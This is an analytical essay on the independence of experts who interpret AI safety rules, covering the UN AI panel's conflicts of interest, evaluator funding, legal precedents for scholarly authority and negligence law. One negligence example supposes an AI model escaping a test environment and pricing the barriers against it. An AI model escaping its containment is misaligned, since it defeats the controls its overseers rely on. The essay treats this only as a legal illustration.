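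The clearest account of pressure in that group comes from the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who led its work on "red lines", uses of AI that the EU would ban outright. He said that the chair, a former Nokia executive, told him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry representatives threatened to leave if the word stayed. Access Now, a digital rights group that accepts some money from technology companies, had argued for red lines. So in this case the people who openly represented companies did more to weaken the text than anyone with a hidden tie is known to have done. This is one case, told largely by people on the losing side, but it suggests that the choice of members can matter more than which of them receive grants.

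### Shared ideas in the AI safety community

An expert with no ties to any company may still belong to a group that makes some conclusions hard to question. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued this about AI safety researchers in a 2024 ethnography, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe an "epistemic community", meaning people who share standards for what counts as knowledge. It grew out of overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find how to do the most good), existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and AI safety.

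According to the ethnography, the community passes on its ideas in four ways: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. These can reinforce one another. A student might read on a forum that advanced AI could soon be catastrophic, follow a career adviser's suggestion to work on the problem, cite the community's forecasts in a paper, and enter it for a prize judged by people who took the same route. Each step is reasonable, but the student may never meet an informed person who doubts the initial claim. In the notes to a later podcast, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency*, Shazeda Ahmed claims more bluntly that the community is "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency".

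If the claim is right, two evaluators with separate budgets may provide less than two independent opinions. Their agreement that a threshold is too low could reflect the evidence or assumptions they both learned early in their careers.

Others see a broader and more self-critical field. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) accepts that AI safety began with a focus on technology that sidelined AI's effects on society, but reports that the field has since responded to such criticism by expanding into governance and the safety of whole systems. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, partly because many of its researchers talk mainly about catastrophes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions outside universities, researchers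 avoided some of academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

One of those strengths is that outsiders check the work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) coded ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue acceptable goals. Nine discussed their remaining uncertainties in some substance, which does not suggest an insular field. But none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. With ten papers and a single coder, the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28 percent. Even that would be low for a field whose results companies use to justify releasing models.

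The ethnography describes how beliefs spread, which doesn't show whether they are false. Epidemiologists also share training, journals and assumptions, and they are often right about epidemics. The critics also have their own circle. The ethnography appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the issue's editors argued that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists constrain what computer scientists can publish. For the same reason, agreement within that group should also count for less.

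The practical response is to mix schools of thought, including those outside AI research. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that governing AI through technical evaluations moves authority from specialists in fields such as consumer protection and civil rights to specialists in AI. A group deciding what "an adequate level" of cybersecurity means would benefit from someone who has protected a bank or a power grid, whatever their views on superintelligence.

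### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in August 2025 to summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts every year. The panel doesn't write or enforce rules, but it is the most ambitious attempt so far to assemble independent AI experts, and all five kinds of independence are relevant to it.

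An open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40, and the General Assembly appointed those 40 to three-year terms in February 2026. The members elected two co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

Guterres said that all 40 members of the UN's AI panel would serve in a personal capacity, "independent of any government, company, or institution", at a press conference transcribed by the UN. Yet four of them work mainly for large US technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. They include Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, both named in SITA's report on the nominations, *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli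 nominovaní do panelu OSN*. In a personal capacity, they don't speak for their employers, but their employers still pay them and decide on their promotions. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), bars UN employees and allows at most two members from any one organisation, but doesn't bar company employees.

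The same resolution requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their terms, but it doesn't require anyone to publish these disclosures. Donations to the Panel, by contrast, must be public.

Independence from governments was more contentious. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running the Panel and more in choosing its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides settled on a vague resolution that left open who would write the Panel's rules of procedure. Ukraine later raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, as Digital Watch reported in *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. A US representative complained of the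 "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, according to the Inquirer.

In its preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, the Panel named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. It gave no amounts or conditions, and no declarations by individual members. A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They objected that readers had to take the Panel's independence on trust, but said the missing information was not evidence of capture.

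They also questioned the Panel's evidence. The Panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relied heavily on figures from developers and organisations close to them. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, on the personal blog flyingpenguin, gives the example of the Panel's claims about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which cited two Anthropic pages and a post by Mozilla, a partner in Anthropic's programme for the model. A panel with no company employees could have the same problem if companies publish most of the available evidence.

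Tucker and colleagues observed that the report's emphasis on catastrophic risk and the most advanced models matched the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. The emphasis might still be right, but the Panel had not explained how it ranked its topics. It had also downplayed disagreement, saying only that "no member endorses every point". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the report's definition of AI, which leaves out the people who design and train the systems. As Salvaggio concedes, the report elsewhere attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions.

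The Umeå researchers asked the Panel to publish its methods, records of its deliberations, its disagreements and every member's interests. They also wanted a permanent committee that could make members with conflicts of interest step aside, pooled funding that no single donor could link to a particular output, and a clearer separation from the UN office that hosts the secretariat. Other bodies do some of this. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps its own confidential but has a standing committee review them. The IPCC example suggests that declarations may not need to be published if someone credible checks them.

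Virginia Dignum, one of the five, had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. The critique discloses this at the end, so readers can decide how much it matters. Its authors were asking roughly the same of the Panel.

The UN's FAQ, written before the critique, answers only part of it. It says that the Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The IPCC lacks this safeguard, since governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. However, the General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference in 2027, so governments keep some leverage over its future. To limit company influence, the FAQ relies on members serving in a personal capacity and disclosing their interests, the two safeguards the Umeå researchers found insufficient.

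In September 2026 Nafeez Ahmed reported, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026), that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after his investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times found close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A conflict of interest is a reason to check someone's work, but it doesn't show that any sentence in the report would otherwise have been different. Those companies would hardly have asked for the report's warnings about self-assessment and the concentration of AI power. But outsiders can't rule out subtler effects while the declarations of interest stay private.

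### Four hard cases

Suppose a company gives a professor $200,000 worth of free use of its model, plus a special version without the usual safeguards. The free use is a gift, and she can declare it. The special version is the bigger problem, because she can't get it from anyone else and the company may be able to withdraw it at will. She is independent enough to write about what a statute means, but less independent when she judges that company's safeguards. The company could remove much of this problem by promising in writing to give her access for a fixed period, whatever she publishes.

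An evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement may still be independent, depending on what the agreement hides. METR let Anthropic redact non-public information from METR's review, but told readers about the redactions. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath is a worse case. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that OpenAI paid the research organisation Epoch AI to create it, and that both agreed to keep the partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised the model's score. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This does not prove that the score was false, but readers had no reason to question it. An evaluator can keep technical secrets and remain fairly independent if the public knows about the relationship and the company cannot change the conclusions.

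A former employee who holds shares may know better than any professor how the company runs its tests. But if her shares are worth $2 million and a strict reading of a norm would cut their value by 5 percent, that reading would cost her $100,000. An old salary might matter less with time, and *Nature* asks authors about conflicts of interest from the past three years and *Science* from the past five, but a shareholder's conflict lasts until she sells. If she can't sell, she could give evidence and leave the judgment to others.

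A philanthropically funded institute takes no company money, but its donors may own shares in AI companies or favour a particular answer. Abdalla and Abdalla cite reporting that Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, received advice on which academic AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. The number of donors also matters. An institute with ten donors, none of whom gives more than 15 percent of its budget, can risk offending any one of them. An institute that gets 80 percent from a single foundation probably can't, even if the foundation has never asked for anything.

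### Does knowledge require dependence?

In all these cases, the people closest to AI systems know the most about them but also depend the most on the companies that build them. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), technology differs from most global-scale scientific problems in that the industry that might face regulation generates and controls the data researchers need and provides much of their funding.

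Outsiders will usually be some months behind a company's staff, who pick up practical knowledge that nobody writes down, so part of the dilemma is unavoidable. Strict rules against conflicts of interest would also exclude many of the people who could catch up. In the Grey Hoodie sample, a ban on anyone who had ever had a financial tie would have left only one eligible person among the 33 AI ethics professors whose financial histories were known. A rule against current, substantial ties to the companies under review would exclude far fewer.

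The company has to be the source of the evidence, but it need not decide who sees it or pay the person who reads it. Abdalla and Abdalla, who are as suspicious of industry as anyone in this debate, accept that critical research is nearly impossible without access to company systems, but they think legislation could force companies to give unaffiliated academics that access.

Institutions can also separate giving evidence from reaching a verdict. Before the UN Panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a separate advisory council through which companies could report on new developments. It would have allowed no more than three experts with industry ties in each working group. By contrast, the Commission's 2018 group gave business nearly half the seats on the body that wrote the text. Under the Oxford design, however,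 experts who learn only what a company council tells them may end up like the industrial hygienists who set chemical limits from the manufacturers' own data. They would need the underlying test records as well as the companies' account of them.

The dilemma is therefore mostly a matter of design, though some lag in knowledge would remain under any design. How much the lag matters depends on the task. Explaining what a clause means, or whether a published test supports a published claim, requires little secret information, and people who can do it independently already exist, though they are hard to identify from today's disclosures. Judging whether an unreleased model is safe requires evidence that only its developer has, so premise 3 holds for that task only where someone other than the developer guarantees the expert's access.

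## How scholars' opinions gained authority in law

Premise 4 is that independent experts' writings on AI safety norms can gain authority over firms, regulators and courts. The oldest evidence that private opinions can gain such authority comes from law. In AD 426 the Roman emperors Theodosius II and Valentinian III ordered judges to follow the writings of five jurists, all long dead. If the five disagreed, the judge had to follow the majority. If they split evenly, the judge had to follow the jurist Papinian, and if Papinian had not addressed the point, the judge could choose.

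Few modern legal systems go that far, but a scholar's opinion can still have authority of three kinds:

- It has formal authority if a rule tells the judge to consult or follow scholars.
- It has persuasive authority if the judge follows it because the argument is good.
- It has practical authority if judges, lawyers and officials all work from the same handbook.

Formal, persuasive and practical authority have different consequences when a judge ignores the scholar. If the authority is formal, the judge has broken a rule and a higher court may reverse the decision. If it is only persuasive, the judge has done nothing wrong, though the judgment may be worse. If it is practical, the judge has broken no rule but has upset the plans of everyone who took advice based on the scholar's handbook.

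### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) settles disputes between states. Article 38(1)(d) of its Statute provides that the Court "shall apply" the teachings of "the most highly qualified publicists", meaning writers on international law. But it admits these teachings only as "subsidiary means" of determining what the law is, so a scholar can help the judges find a rule but cannot make one. This limit was a compromise. According to INFLIBNET's *Teachings of Publicists*, an earlier draft referred to rules of law "derived from" the teachings, and the drafting committee added the words about subsidiary means at the suggestion of its member Baron Descamps.

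The ICJ's Statute says the Court "shall apply" scholars' teachings, which looks like formal authority, but the Court hardly ever cites them. Helmersen (2021), in *Scholarship*, counted only seven citations of teachings, in five of the more than 150 cases the Court had decided. Jalloh (2025), in *Third report on subsidiary means*, explained to the International Law Commission, the UN body that helps to codify international law, that the Court's judges do not read "shall apply" as an obligation. The governing texts of the law-of-the-sea tribunal in Hamburg don't mention teachings at all, and UiT's *The Application of Teachings by the International Tribunal* (2020) found no citations of them in the tribunal's 95 majority opinions. The two courts cite scholars at almost the same rate, so the clause in the ICJ's Statute seems to make little difference to what its judges publish.

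The International Court of Justice rarely cites scholars, but it did so in a 1999 case in which Botswana and Namibia both claimed an island in the Chobe River. An 1890 treaty between Britain and Germany had put the border in the centre of the river's "main channel". The Court referred to an 1887 draft on river navigation by the Institute of International Law, a private society of scholars. The draft described such a border as the median line of the channel. This helped with the treaty's wording, but the judges had to decide which of two channels was the main one. They based that decision largely on physical evidence such as depth and width, and gave the island to Botswana.

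Citations in the Court's judgments probably understate how much the judges use scholarship. Many of them cite it in their separate and dissenting opinions, and the lawyers who appear before them cite it at length. A judge interviewed for Helmersen's *The Application of Teachings by the International Court of Justice* said that references in a draft judgment may "get taken out" before the Court issues it. According to Helmersen, this is because the Court wants its judgments to rest on its own authority rather than on the views of private individuals. Leaving out citations also hides how many of the writers are Western. Helmersen also found that about a third of the judges never cite scholarship even in their own opinions, and that former academics cite it more often than former diplomats do.

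Judges may disagree with the scholars they read, so the evidence that they read scholars is better than the evidence that scholars change their decisions. Scholars' influence also does little to make the law predictable when judges don't cite them. Helmersen argues that states could better foresee the outcome of future cases if the judges cited what they had read.

Nobody formally selects the publicists. Universities and governments pay most of them, and judges choose whom to cite. Helmersen (2019), in *Finding ‘the Most Highly Qualified Publicists’*, found that judges appear to consider the quality of the work, the author's expertise, the author's official positions and whether several authors agree. No procedure exists for settling disagreements between scholars, so each state can cite those who support it. Jalloh's ranking of the most-cited writers reflects the preference for official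 positions. Five of the top ten (Lauterpacht, Fitzmaurice, Hudson, Jennings and de Visscher) were judges of the Court or its predecessor, and Shabtai Rosenne, who ranks first, was for many years a legal adviser to the Israeli foreign ministry. The highest-ranked writer from the Global South is fourteenth.

In May 2025 the International Law Commission's drafting committee provisionally adopted criteria for deciding how much weight scholars' writing deserves. Under *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025), a court should consider how representative the work is, the quality of its reasoning, the expertise of the people involved, how much they agreed and how states received it. For a group of experts, the court should also consider their methods and how they were chosen. The lists are open-ended, but neither mentions who paid for the work.

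### The Swiss Civil Code and continental commentaries

Switzerland gives scholars a clearer formal role. Under Article 1 of the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Swiss Civil Code* (1907), a court first applies the code according to its wording or interpretation. If the code has no relevant provision, the court applies customary law, and if there is no custom either, it decides by the rule it would make as legislator. In doing so, it "shall follow established doctrine and case law", where doctrine means the writings of legal scholars. A judge who must invent a rule therefore can't simply follow personal preference.

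The strength of this duty depends on the language of the text. The English translation, which has no legal force, has "shall follow". In the French text, which does have legal force, the judge *s'inspire des* (closer to "draws inspiration from") solutions found in doctrine and case law, according to droit-bilingue.ch's *Code civil*. Transblawg's *Two translations of the Swiss Civil Code* (2018) reproduces another English version that has "tradition" in place of "case law". A judge must therefore interpret the article before deciding how far to defer to scholars.

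Most cases don't involve a gap in the code, and in those cases scholars influence Swiss and German courts mainly through commentaries. A commentary is a reference book that explains, article by article, what each phrase of a code has come to mean. The German Civil Code, for example, defines negligence as a failure to exercise the care that ordinary dealings require, but it doesn't specify how early in the morning a homeowner must clear ice from the front steps. A commentary collects the decisions about icy steps, describes the standard they share and points out where they conflict. A lawyer can use it to advise the homeowner before anyone falls. If someone does fall, the judge consults the same book and gives a reasoned decision, which the next edition reports and may criticise.

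Commercial publishers pay for most commentaries and recover the cost by selling them to courts, law firms and libraries. Because the money comes from so many buyers, no single litigant can easily influence the text. Editors choose the authors, who include professors, judges and practising lawyers. An author in private practice may, however, have clients who would benefit from a particular reading of the law.

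When scholars disagree, a commentary typically names the authors on each side and identifies the *herrschende Meinung*, or prevailing opinion. Courts can reject this opinion but usually explain why. These practices make disputes easy to see, but counting authors can mislead because several may have copied the same argument from one author.

A handbook can also gain practical authority without deserving it. The standard short commentary on the German code was named after Otto Palandt, a senior legal official under the Nazis, until its publisher renamed it in 2021. Its early editions promoted Nazi legal doctrine, but lawyers still used them.

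### The American Law Institute's Restatements

In American states, much of the law of contracts and accidents comes from court decisions rather than a code, so commentators had no fixed text to explain. In 1923, judges, lawyers and professors founded the American Law Institute, a private body that set out to write one. Its Restatements condense thousands of decisions into numbered rules, each followed by comments, worked examples and notes on the cases.

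The Carnegie Corporation, a charitable foundation, gave about $1 million for the first Restatements. The Institute now relies on its own funds, donations, members' dues and sales. For each project, it appoints a reporter, usually a professor, to write the drafts. Advisers and interested members criticise the drafts, and both the Institute's council and its wider membership must approve the result. Members are supposed to vote on their own professional judgment and set aside their clients' interests.

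A Restatement is persuasive authority, so no court has to follow it. When an Iowa judge faces a question that no Iowa court has answered, the judge can read decisions from the other forty-nine states or start with the relevant section of a Restatement. If the Iowa Supreme Court adopts that section, lower courts in the state must then follow it, even though no legislator voted on the text.

*Relying on Restatements* (Balganesh, 2022) describes the Restatements' influence on judge-made law as enormous. It reports that a search for the phrase "Restatement of" in court records since 1922 returned more than 9,880 results, about two-thirds of them from state courts. A mention doesn't show that the court agreed, and a search for one phrase will miss some citations, but few private texts are used so widely.

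The main criticism of the Restatements is that some change the law they are supposed to describe. In *Kansas v. Nebraska*, a 2015 dispute over river water, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that modern Restatements "are of questionable value, and must be used with caution", in a passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Scalia questions the value of "modern" Restatements*. He thought their authors had stopped describing the law and were instead setting out what they wanted it to be. Yet the American Law Institute's *ALI Winter Quarterly Letter* (2016) counted 71 citations of its publications over three Supreme Court terms, and found that Scalia had written more of the opinions citing them than any other justice.

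The best-known example supports his charge. In 1965 the Institute published section 402A of its second Restatement of Torts, which made sellers liable for injuries from defective products even if they had taken all reasonable care. Only a few courts had clearly accepted such a broad rule, but within about two decades most states had adopted it. Many lawyers think the rule was an improvement, but a judge who adopted it in 1966 believing that it summarised existing law would have been mistaken.

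In the Institute's defence, The ALI Adviser points to the 1923 report on the Institute's founding, which shows that Restatements were never meant merely to summarise undisputed rules. It also notes that the Restatement on liability insurance, which insurers attacked for adopting a minority rule, followed the majority in nearly all its sections. This fairly answers the claim that the Institute has abandoned its original purpose, but it doesn't help a judge who reads only the numbered rule and wants to know how many courts apply it.

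People affected by Restatements have also opposed them. The Washington Legal Foundation (2017), a business-friendly advocacy group, reported that both consumer lawyers and business groups had attacked a draft on consumer contracts. Jane Ginsburg, a Columbia professor advising the Institute on copyright, warned that its copyright draft focused on changing the law. Insurers complained to state legislatures, and in 2018 Ohio's legislature declared that the Restatement on liability insurance was not the state's public policy. Courts can resist too, as Pennsylvania's supreme court did in 2014 when it refused to replace section 402A with the Institute's newer, narrower rules on defective products.

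Publishing the evidence for a rule is one way to settle whether it describes the law. A post on the legal blog Summary, Judgment suggests that anyone making claims about the state of the law should consider a systematic review, which documents how the author searched for cases and what the search found. The reporters for the consumer contracts project tried something similar by counting decisions and publishing the results. Gregory Klass, a law professor at Georgetown, then reread the cases on privacy policies and concluded that they gave the proposed rule much less support than the reporters had claimed. The members still approved the project in 2022, but anyone could at least look up the cases in dispute.

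Judges' membership of the Institute is harder to assess. Lammi (2020), in *Is it Time to Reconsider Judges Role*, questions it because the Institute now works to reform the law. A judge who helped to approve a rule may later face the awkward task of deciding whether to adopt it. But judges know which rules are workable in court, and their participation is probably one reason other judges trust the text.

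### The Tallinn Manual

The Tallinn Manual explains how international law applies to cyber operations, such as one state's use of malicious software to damage another's power grid. No treaty deals specifically with these operations in war. After cyberattacks disrupted Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites in 2007, NATO accredited a cyber defence centre, funded by member governments, in the Estonian capital, Tallinn. The centre invited about twenty experts, led by the American law professor Michael Schmitt, to write the manual, which was published in 2013. They took part in a personal capacity, and the manual does not state NATO's official position. The experts came overwhelmingly from Western countries. The second edition, published in 2017, also covered peacetime operations and added experts from countries including China, Japan, Thailand and Belarus.

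The experts included a numbered rule in the manual only if they reached consensus on it, and they recorded their disagreements in the commentary below the rule. For instance, they could not agree whether Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, amounted to an "armed attack", against which a state may use force to defend itself. According to the commentary, some of the experts thought the damage was serious enough. A government lawyer can therefore tell that the question is open.

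Manuals on the law of war have succeeded before. Jalloh recounts that Francis Lieber, a professor at Columbia, wrote rules for the Union army in the American Civil War, which President Lincoln issued as orders in 1863. Several other countries then produced their own codes, and Lieber's text later became a basis for the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. In 1880 the Institute of International Law adopted a manual on land warfare, which it offered as a basis for national legislation rather than a treaty. Lieber had the advantage of a government that wanted his rules at once and could order its soldiers to obey them.

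The Tallinn Manual has no comparable sponsor, and states have accepted it selectively. More than fifty states took part in consultations that the Dutch government hosted on drafts of the second edition. Rule 4 of that edition forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. In 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said the United Kingdom did not accept that current law contained a specific rule like this for cyber operations. A year later the Dutch government generally endorsed Rule 4. France also treats sovereignty as a binding rule, but rejected the manual's definition of a cyber "attack" in wartime as too narrow.

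In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany examined eleven cyber operations and found little sign that the states involved accepted the manual's rules as a guide to their conduct. Governments often preferred to stay silent or to condemn an attack without naming the law it broke. The manual has more practical authority among lawyers. Military legal advisers use it as a reference, and governments that reject one of its rules often explain how their position differs from it. The manual has given states a common list of questions, but they still disagree on important ones such as sovereignty.

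### Why some texts gained more authority than others

Continental commentaries and Restatements have more influence over decisions than the Tallinn Manual does, and four features help to explain this.

Scholars' opinions that gained authority in law are tied to a fixed text. A commentator and a judge who disagree about an article of German law can at least quote the same words, and the Restatements supplied a fixed text where American law had none. The Tallinn experts also wrote fixed rules, but states dispute whether some of them are law.

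German commentators also have a steady supply of decided cases. German civil courts decide more cases in a day than the ICJ has in its history, so a commentator's mistake about icy steps is soon exposed. International courts have decided almost nothing about cyber operations, so the Tallinn experts must argue largely from analogy.

Judges are the main readers of commentaries and Restatements, and they must give reasons for their decisions. A court that rejects a well-known scholarly opinion without addressing the arguments for it risks an appeal or criticism, whereas a government can usually respond to a cyberattack without publishing any legal reasoning. ICJ judges must also give reasons, but they can adopt a scholar's argument without naming the scholar.

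Finally, legal commentators expect readers to return to their work. A commentator who misreports a case to please a client risks correction by a rival, and the publisher may find someone else for the next edition. The same applies to the Tallinn Manual, since the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence announced work on a third edition in 2020. A consultant who writes one report for one client has less to lose from misreporting.

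Four famous cases cannot show which of these features are necessary, and many treatises that nobody cites may have had several of them. The cases also give premise 4 weaker support than they seem to, because many of the successful authors were insiders. Papinian held one of the highest offices in the Roman Empire. Judges and practising lawyers help to write commentaries and approve Restatements, and five of the ten writers ICJ judges cite most had sat on the Court or its predecessor. Private opinions can acquire legal authority, but there are fewer examples of this happening when the writers had no position in the system they were interpreting.

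## Where outside interpretation can enter AI safety rules

Scholars' opinions gained authority in law mainly where someone had to decide cases and give reasons. Hardly anyone has yet decided a case under AI safety rules, but judges in negligence suits, the officials who enforce the EU AI Act, and auditors who check a company's claims will have to say what particular rules require. Whether they can use outside experts' writing depends partly on the rules' wording, because some open-ended terms refer to the state of knowledge and others to what companies already do.

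### Open-ended terms and the writing that could fill them

| Phrase | Where it appears | Writing that would naturally supply its content |
|---|---|---|
| "state of the art" | EU AI Act and Code of Practice, on testing models | Published research from universities, institutes and companies |
| "an adequate level" of cybersecurity | EU AI Act | Security standards and specialist guidance |
| "industry-consensus best practices" | SB 53, on safety frameworks | Guidance from company groups such as the Frontier Model Forum |
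| "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" | EU AI Act, on tools that can make sexual images of real people without consent | Research on filters and how often they fail |

The term "state of the art" gives academics their best chance to influence how the Code is interpreted. The Code's glossary describes best practice as what providers themselves accept, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Suppose every large developer tested for biological risk with multiple-choice questions, and published studies had shown that the answers reveal little about that risk. An academic could then argue that the test was best practice but not state of the art.

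SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Academics can help to write the standards. On industry consensus, however, an outsider can only report whether one exists. That is useful if a company claims a consensus that doesn't exist, but it gives no basis for arguing that the whole industry is wrong.

New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 nearly word for word, so it raises the same difficulty. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have left more room for outside interpretation. It barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a test that doesn't refer to anyone's existing practice. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments replaced it with language modelled on California's.

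European legislators are still adding open-ended terms. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that, since 2 December 2026, the provider of an image tool breaks the law if the tool lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" and sexual images of real people made without their consent are a reasonably foreseeable result, even if the provider never intended them. The recitals, the explanatory passages before a law's articles, describe adequate measures as ones that reflect the state of the art.

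### Negligence suits

Someone harmed by an AI system may be able to sue its developer for negligence, and the court must then decide what care was reasonable. Industry custom is evidence on that question but does not settle it. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the court held a tug owner liable for not having working radios on its tugs, even though industry custom did not require them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Catastrophic Liability* to argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States. A court could treat the risk management framework published by NIST, the US standards agency, as evidence of reasonable practice, although no general law requires developers to follow it.

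*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that courts in negligence cases assess foreseeability objectively, so a developer can't use its own policy to limit what it should have foreseen. SB 53, by contrast, measures a developer against its own framework.

Some scholars express reasonable care as an inequality. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution when P × L > B, where P is the probability of the harm that the precaution would prevent, L is the size of the loss and B is the cost of the precaution. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) criticises this test as too close to utilitarianism. Suppose an escape from a test environment would do $400 million of damage, and a stronger barrier costing $3 million would cut the probability of an escape from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The barrier would prevent an expected loss of $6 million (1.5 percent of $400 million), so omitting it would be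 negligent. If it cut the probability only to 1.5 percent, it would prevent an expected loss of $2 million, and omitting it would be reasonable. To apply the test, a court would need to know how often such barriers fail, which jurors can't work out for themselves and which the defendant has a reason to underestimate.

Courts get such estimates from expert witnesses. In US federal courts, the judge first decides whether an expert's methods are reliable enough for the jury to hear the testimony, and may consider whether other specialists have tested, reviewed and accepted those methods. Published research therefore affects who may testify as well as what they say. A lawyer can also read passages from a treatise or article to the jury as evidence while an expert is on the stand, once an expert or the judge has recognised the work as a reliable authority.

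Each side normally pays its own expert witnesses, which makes them highly dependent on the party that hired them. A commentary published two years before the accident has an advantage over them because it could not have been written to suit either party. If it stated that specialists had abandoned the test the company used, a lawyer could read that passage to the company's witness, who would have to explain why the specialists were wrong.

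Jurors may still struggle to judge between two experts. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that assessing whether an AI's outputs were reasonable takes machine-learning expertise that most judges and juries lack. It proposes that courts look instead at how the developer built the system, including whether the developer kept tamper-evident records and whether the system paused before irreversible actions. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the tugboat reasoning to such records, arguing that a developer with safety logs and risk assessments available has a duty to act on them, just as the tug owners should have listened for storm warnings. It also cites a section of the Restatement of Torts under which courts consider a defendant's unusual knowledge. On that view, a company that knows more about its model than anyone else must meet a higher standard. No court has yet settled whether this reasoning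 applies to AI developers.

English law gives industry opinion more weight in professional negligence cases. Under the *Bolam* test, a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion accepts the practice as proper, provided the practice survives logical scrutiny. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* assumes that AI developers would count as professionals. If that is right, a company could defend weak testing by calling respected engineers from its rivals as witnesses. Outside experts would then have to show that the practice was illogical, which is harder than showing that a better one existed.

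In 2024 the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, began a project on civil liability for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld of New York University. The project will produce Principles rather than a Restatement. The Institute usually addresses Principles to legislatures, agencies and companies, but also writes them for courts in fields too new to have much law to restate. A judge with a novel AI case could use them, provided the text makes clear which rules courts have adopted and which the Institute recommends.

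### Regulators and the EU's scientific panel

A regulator can adopt an outside interpretation of a rule without waiting for a lawsuit. The European Commission has a practical reason to do so, because its enforcement unit for general-purpose models is far smaller than the legal and technical staffs of the companies it oversees. The Next Web reported that the unit had 36 people when its new powers took effect in August 2026.

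The AI Act also gives the Commission a scientific panel of outside experts, which has 60 members according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission selects them, but they must be independent of AI providers and may not take instructions from anyone. Unlike members of the UN panel, they must publish declarations of interests. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

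The panel's distinctive power is to issue a qualified alert, a reasoned warning to the AI Office. It can do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then demand information, test the model itself or appoint independent experts, including panel members, to test it. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf.

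For example, a company might train a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, just below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If panel members found that the model could do everything the largest models can, they could issue an alert. They would have to justify the alert by explaining which abilities amount to "high impact capabilities", a term in the Act that Kierans and colleagues find largely unclear. Their explanation would be an expert interpretation of the law, and other providers could learn from it if the Commission published it. But the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert or accept its reasoning.

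Much interpretation currently happens in the Signatory Taskforce, which includes the AI Office and companies that signed the Code, but no independent scholars. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the Office told the Taskforce's July 2026 meeting that data on how people use a model can form part of the monitoring the Code requires after release. It also said that providers may rely on marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. These clauses consider only the danger a model adds to what is already available. The Office published a report of the meeting, so outsiders could criticise these interpretations, but only after the companies had discussed them with the Office.

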